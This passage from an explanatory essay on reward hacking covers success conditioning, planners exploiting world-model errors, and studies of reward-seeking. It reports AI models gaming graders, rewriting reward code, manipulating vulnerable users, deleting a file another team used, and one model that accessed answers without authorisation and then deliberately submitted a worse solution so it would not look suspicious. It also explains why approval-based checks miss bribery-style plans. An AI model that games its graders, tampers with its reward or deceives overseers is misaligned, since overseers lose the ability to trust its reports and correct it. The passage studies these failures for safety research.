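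The same thing can happen when the condition is a goal. Conditioning on "approved" does not make the circumstances favourable, but the model predicts as though they were. Suppose experienced builders used shallow foundations only where a survey had found firm rock, and the surveys are missing from the recordings. Shallow foundations then have an excellent approval record. A system conditioned on approval will favour them even on a riverbank that nobody has surveyed, in effect assuming firm rock. The bridge may then collapse even though no one has tampered with anything.

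The problem disappears if the model is given the survey. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the observations reveal enough about what the expert knew.

### A guarantee of improvement

These failures make conditioning look unreliable as a way of choosing actions, but Russo gives a strong argument in its favour. The method he analyses, success conditioning, collects attempts, keeps the successful ones and trains a system to imitate the actions in them. Developers of language models often do this by fine-tuning a model on its own highest-rated answers. Russo proved that, if the imitation is exact, the new policy never has a lower chance of success than the old one. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.)

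His theorem identifies what the method optimises. It finds the largest improvement, estimated from the situations the old policy visits, among all policies that stay within a certain distance of the old one. The distance is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a),

averaged over the situations that occur in successful attempts. Because each squared change is divided by the action's old probability, it is costly to give much weight to an action that was rare before. With a fixed limit of 1, for example, an action that began at 1 in 100,000 could rise to only about 0.3%. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of distance between distributions, the same limit would let it rise to about 12%.

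In success conditioning, the limit equals a quantity that Russo calls action-influence, so the user doesn't set it. Action-influence measures how much the chance of success varies between the old policy's actions, relative to the average chance. In each situation, it equals both the relative improvement and the distance moved, if the improvement counts only the change of policy at that step.

Russo's example has two slot machines that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. The old policy plays each half the time and succeeds half the time. Among its successes, 49.5% came from the first machine and 50.5% from the second, so the new policy plays them in those proportions. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always playing the second machine would give 0.505, so the method has closed 1% of the gap. The relative improvement is 0.00005/0.5, or 0.0001, and the chi-squared distance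 is also 0.0001. When the method fails, the policy hardly changes, which Russo points out is easy to detect.

Russo attributes the losses that Paster and colleagues found to a mismatch between the success label and the goal, which would make them consistent with the guarantee. In the gambling game, an episode counted as a success if it paid 1, but the goal was a high average payoff. If the label measures what the user wants, luck may slow the improvement but can't reverse it.

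The word "conservative" can mislead, though, because the limit depends on the data and can be very large. If the planner's own actions caused all the corruption in the hard bridge task, one round of imitation would raise its rate of forgery from 1 in 100,000 to about 48%. The chi-squared distance would then be about 23,000, compared with 0.0001 for the slot machines. Success conditioning makes small changes when all the actions work about equally well, but very large ones when success is rare and one unusual action nearly always produces it.

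### When success means recorded approval

Russo's guarantee applies to whatever the success label measures. If the label is a recorded approval, exact imitation never makes recorded approval less likely, but the guarantee doesn't cover the bridge itself.

Russo has a separate result for labels that differ from the true goal. Compare the estimated improvement in good results from conditioning on recorded approval with the improvement from conditioning on good results directly. In any one situation, their ratio is

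√(I_approval / I_good) × correlation,

where each I is the action-influence for that label, and the correlation describes how closely a plan's advantage in winning approval tracks its advantage in producing good bridges. A label that varies more sharply between plans can speed up real progress, as long as the correlation is positive. If the correlation is negative, good results become rarer while approvals become more common.

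Both can happen in turn if the system repeats the process, carrying out the copied plans and retraining on the newly approved ones. Suppose that 49.9% of plans are careless and produce a sound bridge 10% of the time, while 50% are careful and do so 30% of the time. The inspector approves exactly the sound bridges. The remaining 0.1% of plans forge the record, always win approval and never produce a sound bridge. Repeated exact conditioning then gives these results:

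| Rounds of conditioning | Plans that forge | Recorded approval | Sound bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 25.4% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 34.0% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.4% |
| 6 | 73.3% | 81.3% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 97.8% | 1.0% |

For two rounds the method does what the town wants, because most of the variation in approval is between careful and careless work. After that, nearly all the remaining plans are careful or forged, and the forged ones get approval more often. Recorded approval rises in every round, so the turning point doesn't show in the record. Russo suggests measuring improvement by how far the policy has moved, but here that would measure only the improvement in approval.

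### What repeated rounds converge on

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the general rule behind this pattern. For a single decision, the share of plan a after k rounds is proportional to

π₀(a) · P(approved | a)ᵏ.

Repeated conditioning counts a plan's original rarity only once but counts its chance of approval in every round. Douglas and colleagues proved that the process converges on an optimal policy for tasks with finitely many steps, situations and actions, if the first policy gives every action some probability. "Optimal" here means most likely to receive the success label. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) extends convergence to a broad class of decision problems and derives rates for some of them. If the label is recorded approval, enough rounds of conditioning lead to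 the same plan as an exhaustive search, or to a mixture of plans tied for the highest chance of approval.

How soon this happens depends on the gap between the plans' chances of approval. In the footbridge example, the honest plan had a 0.9 chance and the corrupt plan had a 0.999 chance, but only 1 in 100,000 proposals was corrupt. Each round multiplies the odds of corruption by 1.11, so it takes about 110 rounds before the corrupt plan is more common. If guards limit tampering to a 60% success rate, the odds shrink by a third each round and tampering eventually disappears.

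These results assume exact conditioning. If the first round samples 1,000 histories, the corrupt plan has about a 1% chance of appearing at all, and a system that learned only from those histories might never produce it. Russo notes that success conditioning has no built-in exploration, so it can also get stuck on a poor policy. Real training can also err in the opposite direction, because a neural network may give some probability to actions it never saw succeed.

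Russo also connects repeated conditioning to ordinary reinforcement learning. If the system takes only one small training step on its successes before collecting new attempts, the update points in the same direction as that of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy to raise its expected reward. Conditioning therefore differs most from reward-based training when the system conditions only once, on histories that its selected behaviour has not yet shaped.

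Douglas and colleagues describe another limitation of a single round, which they call predictor-policy incoherence and which might offer some protection. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. The recorded players chose at random, so only a quarter of those who started with a diamond won. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow that diamond with two more. Its first choice reflects how the recorded players would have continued, and they usually wouldn't have chosen two more diamonds.

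A multi-step forgery has the same structure. If people in the recordings who obtained the camera password seldom completed the remaining steps, obtaining it is weak evidence of later approval, and a single round of conditioning will underrate it. Retraining removes this protection against the forgery, just as in the card game the chance of starting with a diamond rises from one third after the first round to one half after the second and two thirds after the third.

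Douglas and colleagues found that retraining helps, but has limits. They trained a small model on every possible game of tic-tac-toe and conditioned it on winning against a random opponent. Playing first, it scored 0.71 on average, counting a draw as half a win, and two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.83. Their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily over those rounds, and the theory predicts a fall only in the limit. In a second test, a model learned to open a padlock by imitating experts. The experts knew the whole code, part of which changed from game to game. Retraining cut the model's measured self-delusion about eightfold but raised its accuracy only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

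Retraining models on their own outputs is already common and tends to make them more capable. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want to preserve a model's limitations, or even build training data that produces them, so that the model stays mistaken about which complex sequences of actions it could carry out.

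## What if the predictor is simply wrong about the approval?

So far, the planner in the bridge example has had an accurate world model. Real models make errors, and some errors favour bad plans. Suppose the model doesn't account for inspectors zooming in on photographs. It gives a cheap, thin deck a 99% chance of approval because the deck looks sound at normal size. The crew builds it, but the inspector zooms in, sees cracks and rejects the bridge.

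The plan to pay the inspector had a similar forecast, 99.9%. The planner's calculation treats the two plans alike, since each is a list of actions with a high predicted chance of approval. The record for the thin deck reads "rejected", contrary to the model's forecast, while the record for the payment plan reads "approved", as predicted.

A better predictor would correct the forecast for the deck, but it would still predict, correctly, that paying the inspector wins approval. Better prediction can even lead the planner to the payment. A crude model might predict that money has no effect on inspectors, which would give the planner no reason to pay anyone. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, an online essay, notes that an agent with a sufficiently accurate world model can predict that tampering will bring a large reward without having tried it.

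Better prediction can also discourage tampering, if the model had overestimated how often it works. In the guarded button example, tampering worked 60% of the time and honest work 90%. A planner whose model predicted that tampering would work 99% of the time would try it, but would choose honest work if the model had the correct figure.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines both failures formally. Let J_T(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect if the world follows the model T. A learned model T′ is exploitable if, for some pair of policies,

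J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π),

so that the true dynamics T favour π while the learned model favours π′. Reward hacking has the same definition, with two reward functions in place of the two models. The thin deck is a case of model exploitation. The payment is a case of reward hacking, where approval is one reward and a sound bridge is the other. Nobody can exploit a perfect model, because T and T′ are then identical, but the two reward functions still differ.

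The paper proves that a planner free to choose any policy will find some pair in the wrong order, unless the learned model ranks all policies exactly as reality does or doesn't distinguish between them at all. The mistake may be tiny, though, and the paper shows how far ahead a planner can look before it becomes large. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the probability of any outcome of a single action. The learned model and reality cannot then disagree about a pair of policies by more than one step's full reward each, as long as the effective horizon is at most

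H = 1 + 1/√δ.

With δ at 1 in 10,000, the horizon is 101 steps. With δ at 1 in 100, it is only 11.

### How search finds the errors

A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted approval tends to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a true 50% chance of approval, and the model's forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Because every plan has the same true chance, the planner picks the one that the model overrates most. The forecast for that plan will be about 66%, or about 58% if there are only ten plans.

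The cross-entropy method (CEM), a common way to plan with learned world models, repeats this kind of selection many times. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a version that works as follows:

1. Draw 300 sequences of actions at random from a broad distribution.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence will end. The predicted cost is the distance between that end and the goal.
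3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Adjust the distribution to fit those 30.
5. Repeat from the first step. After 30 iterations, return the mean of the distribution as the plan.

CEM can keep a sequence at the third step either because the sequence is good or because the model underestimates its cost, and it cannot distinguish between the two cases.

The main test used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the future as compressed image features from an encoder. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues gave the planner 148 problems and executed its current plan in a simulator after every iteration. Success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The planner found a successful plan at some iteration for 122 of the problems, but its final plan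 failed on 64 of those.

They also measured how much of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. On average, 85% did after 10 iterations but only 44% after 20, so by then CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point. The other six lost at most 8%. The seven included three world models and two planning methods, so the effect is not limited to CEM or to DINO-WM.

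Earlier evidence had suggested that CEM was fairly safe from this. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared predicted and simulated costs on a maze task. The gap between them grew steadily when the planner followed the model's gradients, but there was practically none with CEM. Tian and colleagues also found that CEM with DINO-WM lost no problems on that task, but the maze turned out to be a poor guide to other tasks.

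More search does not always hurt. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested this on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. One large search solved 70 of 144 problems, while the same amount of search split into several smaller ones, with new observations in between, solved 52. On the same task, *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) reports a case where extra planning halved the predicted cost but turned a success into a failure. However, every change of outcome in that experiment came from one of its eight scenes, so the case is only an example.

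The way a planner searches also affects how often the model's errors lead it to a bad plan. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept DINO-WM fixed and changed how CEM draws its candidates. The model reads actions in blocks of five, and the standard planner draws all five independently, so their random movements partly cancel out. The new version draws one action and repeats it five times. On Wall, with replanning allowed, this cut failures from 13 to 2 in 150 attempts, so at least 11 of the failures were avoidable with the same imperfect model.

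### Correcting the model

The errors on Wall came from the training data, in which the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model therefore predicted only half the true change in the agent's position, so CEM chose actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rose from 39% to 82%. In a smaller test, the same retraining with the faulty positions reached only 42%.

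A better model helps elsewhere too. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) looked for failures in which the model's cost estimate rose more than fivefold once it was given the result of the plan. On a cube-moving task, such failures made up 23.3% of all attempts with one model and 2.0% with an improved one.

The closest experimental parallel to a wrongly predicted approval comes from robot training. In *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a world model generates video of what a robot's actions would do, and a second network classifies the video as a success or failure. The generated video may show a firm grasp when the real robot would drop the object. Training on such false successes rewards the robot for actions that work only in the video. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports this result in several comparison runs, where robots learned actions that earned high reward in the model but were useless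 in reality.

Jiang and colleagues start many of the generated videos close to the critical moment, so errors have fewer steps to build up. They also collect new recordings after the robot's behaviour has changed and retrain the world model on them. On a standard set of simulated tasks, this raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5% for robots with little prior training. An earlier method that also trained entirely inside a world model reached 50.9%.

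Retraining on the planner's own mistakes is not always enough. Agrawal and colleagues tried it for gradient-based planning on Push-T and Wall, and success stayed at 76% and 80%. Success rose to 92% and 96% when they slightly altered the recorded states and actions, in whatever direction most increased the model's prediction error, and trained on the altered versions.

Both kinds of retraining assume that people can either recover from the mistake or anticipate it. An online post, *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, considers a planner whose approval forecasts come from a reward model, a network trained to predict people's judgements. The planner can find a plan that the reward model overrates without having tried anything like it. If carrying out the plan causes a disaster, the feedback comes too late. The planner might even have a reason to prevent the feedback, since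 a corrected reward model would give its plan a lower score.

### Misleading the model from outside

A model can also be wrong because someone has altered its inputs. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, made small changes to an image's pixels so that four world models mistook one situation for another. In one test, a model compared a plan suited to the real situation with a plan suited to the false one. On three control tasks, the altered image led it to rank the wrong plan higher in 90%, 63% and 77% of cases.

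In these models, an encoder turns an image into a short code, and a predictor forecasts the next code from that code and an action. If an altered picture of one situation gets the same code as a picture of another, the predictor must make the same forecast for both when given the same action. Rathbun and colleagues prove that no predictor can then be correct in both situations if the action affects them differently. In their experiments, training the predictor on altered images brought little or no improvement.

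Training the encoder to give each altered image the same code as the original worked much better, cutting the wrong preferences to 15%, 13% and 7%. The attacks assumed full access to the model's internals, so they show the worst case. Simpler defences hold up less well against an attacker who plans for them. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested image compression, smoothing and added noise on four agents and 20 tasks, and these restored only part of the lost performance.

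For the town, a robust encoder would help if someone added faint noise to a photograph so that the model mistook a cracked bridge for a sound one. Its guarantee covers only small changes to an image that leave the real situation as it was, so it doesn't cover a plan that turns the camera to a different bridge, which changes the situation itself.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues tested whether a planner can detect the plans that its model overrates, even if the model cannot be corrected. They first tried scores computed from the prediction alone, and measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Wall, the predicted cost scored 0.51, the distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example scored 0.47, and the best of several other measures scored 0.56.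 These near-chance results are expected, because the search has already selected for plans whose predicted ends look like success.

The round-trip check addresses this by using the actions as well. A small second network learns from real recordings to infer which actions lead from one state to the next. During planning, it infers the actions that would normally produce the predicted states, and the planner penalises a candidate if these differ from the candidate's own actions. The check compares only the sum of each block of five actions, because the states before and after a block don't determine the individual actions. On Wall, an overrated plan might contain very large actions but predicted states that move only a normal distance, and the check detects this mismatch.

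| CEM with DINO-WM on Wall | Success of final plan | Solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39% | 52% |
| With the round-trip check | 76% | 10% |
| With corrected training data | 82% | 5% |

The check did not require correcting the world model and added only 0.2% to the planning time. Even stopping CEM at its best iteration would have given only 56%. The check did not significantly improve planners that rarely lost solved problems.

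Let ĉ be a plan's predicted cost, r the mismatch between its actions and its predicted states, and λ the weight of the penalty. The check makes the planner prefer a sound plan to a failing one if

λ · [r(failing) − r(sound)] > ĉ(sound) − ĉ(failing).

The failing plan must therefore be less consistent with its own prediction than the sound plan, by enough to outweigh its lower predicted cost.

A plan that corrupts the approval doesn't meet this condition if the model correctly predicts the plan's effects. If the predicted cost in the footbridge example is one minus the chance of approval, the honest plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and the plan with the payment has one of 0.001, so the right-hand side is 0.099. But the second plan includes paying the inspector, the model predicts that she receives money, and a network inferring the actions from the predicted states would find a payment. Neither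 plan has a mismatch, so the left-hand side is zero however large λ is. A learned model might predict an unfamiliar act like bribery badly enough to trigger the penalty, but that protection would disappear as the model improved.

Watching the results has the same limit. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that success rose from 36% to 52% when the planner observed the real outcome after each step and planned again, instead of relying on its predictions throughout. In the bridge example, the planner would see that the inspector had rejected the thin deck. But after a successful bribe, it would see "approved" in the record, as predicted. To catch the bribe, the town would need evidence about why the approval occurred, perhaps from the model's internal state.

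## Do trained AI systems pursue the approval signal?

The bridge planner pursues approval because its designers wrote a procedure to do so, whereas a language model trained by reward contains no such procedure. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs earn more reward, and the developers then have to find out what it aims at, if anything. Observing its behaviour may not tell them, because the goal and the approval may coincide, as they do in the first phase of Arbital's toy problem.

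### What reward does to a policy

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward usually doesn't become a trained system's main aim. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations by which it recognises rubbish, picks it up and carries it. The robot may later learn that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button. Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to press the button itself, because training has never reinforced decisions made for the button's sake. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and leave more rubbish on the floor.

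Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that seek it, just as evolution selected for the spread of genes without making that people's goal. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies reward. If the target in a training maze is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours getting reward.

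The earlier example of repeated conditioning shows how this could work for approval. There, half the plans were careful and won approval 30% of the time, 0.1% forged the record and always won it, and the average over all plans was 20.09%. Suppose REINFORCE trains a simple policy that has one adjustable score for each kind of plan. The average first change to a score is proportional to

π(a) · [P(approved | a) − P(approved)].

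For careful plans this is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2009), or about 0.05, and for forgery it is 0.001 × (1 − 0.2009), or about 0.0008. The first update raises the score of careful plans about 62 times as much as the score of forgery. With exact updates and unlimited training, the learner would still eventually settle on forgery. But Turner points out that such convergence results assume the learner keeps trying every action, and a real system that did so would soon destroy itself.

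A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without using a world model to plan. Critics reply that capable systems will plan with world models, at least for important decisions, as people do. Turner accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, because it is built to maximise reward. His argument also doesn't cover the bridge planner, which is built to choose plans by their predicted approval.

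The essay also left open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Turner has since written that he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned the concept of reward from text. They can therefore reason about reward early in training, and training can strengthen that reasoning. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably gives up its task to increase its own reward signal.

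### Can feedback discourage aiming at the feedback?

Turner debated this with Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. Turner objected to Dewey's claim that reinforcement learners maximise reward by definition, and Demski agreed that the definition doesn't explain the danger. Demski worried instead that no feedback can penalise a system for aiming at the feedback process.

Suppose two equally competent systems each complete 1,000 bridge projects, one aiming at sound bridges and the other at approval. On 20 projects the inspector is mistaken and will approve only an unsound design. The first system gets 980 approvals, while the second can get all 1,000 if it can predict her mistakes. If she makes no mistakes, the systems tie. The feedback therefore never favours the system that aims at sound bridges, however often the inspector errs. Extra penalties don't change this, because they are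 part of the feedback too. In Demski's example, a system trained not to interfere with the circuits that carry its reward would still be free to manipulate the people who give the reward.

Turner replied that the order of learning could matter. A system might come to care about making diamonds before it learns anything about its own training. By the time it does, it may already get so much reward that later updates hardly change it. Demski tentatively doubted this. As he understands large neural networks, something like every candidate aim is present from the start, so the order in which evidence arrives makes little difference. He thought this might be truer of language models than of systems trained by reinforcement learning.

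Demski and Turner also disagreed about how training works. Demski pictured it as ruling out bad hypotheses, including hypotheses about where reward comes from. Turner thinks that reinforcement learning strengthens tendencies to act, and that these tendencies need not involve predicting reward.

Demski's argument is strongest when a system can notice that the approved result and the good result differ. If the two never differ in training, his argument shows only that training cannot rule out a system that seeks approval, which is compatible with Turner's view that training doesn't necessarily produce one.

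### Aiming at results or at evaluations

Turner has also argued against building agents that aim at high evaluations of their plans. Suppose people want diamonds and build an agent to find plans that a clever evaluator expects to yield many. The agent's goal is then a high estimate from the evaluator. A plan that leads the evaluator to expect a million diamonds serves that goal even if it produces none. Turner would rather train an agent to care about diamonds directly.

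One reply to Turner was that some tasks can't be done without evaluating plans. If a system has no good behaviour to copy and can't practise enough to learn by trial and error, it has to predict the results of several plans and compare them by some measure. A program that plays Go can do this safely because the rules define exactly what counts as a win. But a system that designs bridges would have to use a learned measure of what makes a bridge good, and its search could exploit errors in that measure. Turner answered that he objected to making the evaluation itself the goal, not to planning with a world model.

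Another critic pointed out that an agent that aims at evaluations may trick the evaluator, while an agent with goals of its own may have learned the wrong ones. A planner trained to care about bridges might instead have learned to care about long spans. Turner's argument identifies a weakness in the first design, but choosing between the two designs requires an estimate of how likely each failure is. Demski calls wireheading an easy problem when the designers can write down the evaluation, and a hard one when the evaluation has to come from a person.

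### Testing what a model aims at

One way to distinguish the two aims is to change what a model believes about its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this in a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and related behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that users or developers prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If f is the style, the measure is

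gap = rate of f (grader wants f, others don't) − rate of f (others want f, grader doesn't).

A model that serves the grader has a large positive gap. The researchers didn't just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. They also needed the second authority, because a model that learned only that graders like a style might use it after inferring that users like it too.

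The researchers applied the test to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could complete its task only by using the tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

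| Checkpoint | Documents imply the grader rewards completing the task | Documents imply the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint broke its promise at nearly the same high rate before it had seen any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that good behaviour late in training can depend heavily on what the model believes its grader rewards.

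The measure also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with openly available parameters, training on reward hacking raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes three more versions of that model, one trained to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version favoured.

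These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what its grader wants. They don't refute Turner's prediction, which concerns systems that try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it. The late checkpoint did what it believed the grader preferred, without interfering with the grader. The test also doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used.

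Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to train away, for much the same reason Demski gives. A reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly earns high reward, so training has nothing to penalise. If it misbehaves and the developers train against the misbehaviour, it may only learn more about what gets rewarded in that situation.

### Tampering with the reward itself

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), was an early test of whether milder gaming leads to tampering. They trained language models on a series of tasks that the models could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery, and then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. Some models rewrote the code without having been trained to do so, in less than 0.2% of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes the low rate as support for his view, but the experiment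 did show that training on milder gaming can lead to tampering. Retraining the models not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. The rate is a poor guide to current systems because the experiment used 2024 models in an artificial setting.

Two studies from November 2026 made tampering much easier. They used small agents whose extra reward came from simulated internal needs, so neither study tested human approval. In the main task of *Satisfied, Not Solving*, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs, each starting at 0.5, and its "drive" D was the sum of their squares, or 0.75. At each step it received the fall in D as a reward. Added over an episode, those rewards come to

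(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75.

Some agents could also take an action that reset all their needs to zero. Agents solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs with that action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

Solving the task would still have earned more reward. An agent that never solved it could earn at most 0.75 in total, while the best solutions found earned at least 1.46 on every layout checked, with the reset action available. An ideal agent would press reset once or twice and still reach the goal. The trained agents behaved almost randomly. Late in training, the four groups of runs pressed reset on about 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing among its seven actions at random. The easy reward seems to have stopped the agents from learning the task rather than taught them to tamper skilfully. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1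 for each press raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 20 to all 20.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) asked whether a computer search could find internal rewards that avoid the problem. The search tried many combinations of simulated needs and kept those that helped agents learn. With the winning reward, 20 of 20 runs succeeded on the key-and-door task, but only 4 of 20 did when a free reset action was added. That shortcut had been absent during the search, so the search could not have selected for resistance to it. The same would apply to a town that chose its approval procedure from projects where nobody could edit the records.

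### Gaming in current models

AI companies have also found their own models gaming graders. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. In another training run, an accidental penalty on written reasoning made a model mention its shortcuts less often, but the paper does not show that the model took fewer of them.

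Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. It had considered how a checker would interpret the result, which a simple habit of taking shortcuts would not explain. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but awareness alone doesn't show that a model is trying to please the grader.

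The rate of gaming varies widely between models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that ran models through 25 scenarios, five times for each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of its runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. Gray Swan counts crossing boundaries as gaming, as well as fooling the scorer. In one example, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

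The low rates show that frequent cheating is not an inevitable result of training. They are weaker evidence of what the models aim at, since a system that wanted approval and suspected a test would also avoid cheating. High rates are ambiguous too. *why do models task game*, a 2026 study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models that misreport their work often show no plan to deceive in their written reasoning. Across many models, those that cheated more on long tasks were also more likely to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. One possible explanation is a general habit of producing whatever looks like a good answer, which could win approval even if the models don't aim for it.

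Models that do reason about graders can misjudge them. OpenAI describes how a model might recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the graders reward obeying every instruction, including dangerous ones. By the end of capabilities-focused training, some of the models' reasoning about oversight had become so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

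### Approval from people who see only part of the result

Training can also produce misleading behaviour in a system that has no concept of approval, as long as misleading results earn better ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive ways to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Additional safety training and filtering by other models helped in some cases, but made the manipulation subtler in others.

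Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied the problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements supply the reward. They assumed that the people see only part of what the system does. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy's results, E⁺(π) the average amount by which people overestimate that value, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which they underestimate it. The value they believe they are getting is then

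J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Let π maximise J_obs, and let π* be the policy that is truly best. If π is worse than π*, so that J(π) < J(π*), it can still look at least as good only if its errors are more flattering:

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) > E⁺(π*) − E⁻(π*).

So π must increase people's overestimates, reduce their underestimates, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". Scott Emmons, a co-author, illustrates both in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Filan. A child told to clean the house might sweep dirt under the couch, which makes the house look cleaner than it is. Or he might keep carrying his broom through the living room so that his parents see him working, although this takes longer and interrupts their television.

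Suppose the inspector of the bridge can't see below the waterline and therefore slightly undervalues good foundations. With illustrative values, three plans might compare as follows:

| Plan | True value | Inspector's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best bridge | 10 | 8 |
| Bridge with poor foundations and an impressive deck | 4 | 9 |
| Good bridge, delayed so that divers can photograph the foundations | 9 | 9 |

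Training on the inspector's estimates favours both the second plan, which is deceptive inflation, and the third, which is overjustification, over the best one. Approval of the second plan would be mistaken, but it would be corrupted if the crew had disabled an underwater camera to hide the foundations.

The definitions don't refer to the system's intentions or to any model it has of the inspector. Emmons explains that they are meant to cover behaviour learned by trial and error, so the theorem applies whichever side is right about what trained systems aim at. The theorem assumes that training has found the policy with the highest estimated value, which real training may not do. Filan also questions whether overjustification is always a failure. The divers' photographs lower the value of this bridge from 10 to 9, but they show the town what is under the water, which could help it judge the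 next planner it trains.

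## Does judging plans before they are carried out remove the problem?

When a planner scores plans by a verdict that comes later, it can gain by changing whoever or whatever gives the verdict. One widely discussed remedy keeps the world model and the search but changes how plans are scored. The planner still predicts what each plan would lead to, but it scores that future with the evaluator as it is before the plan begins and ignores what the evaluator would say afterwards.

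### The two objectives side by side

Suppose the town can write its standard for bridges as a computer program. The program takes a description of the river crossing and returns a score from 0 to 1, and the planner is able to rewrite it. Let sₜ be the state of the crossing in year t, and Uₜ the version of the program in use that year. Over ten years, a planner that aims at future verdicts maximises the expected value of

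U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + U₁₀(s₁₀).
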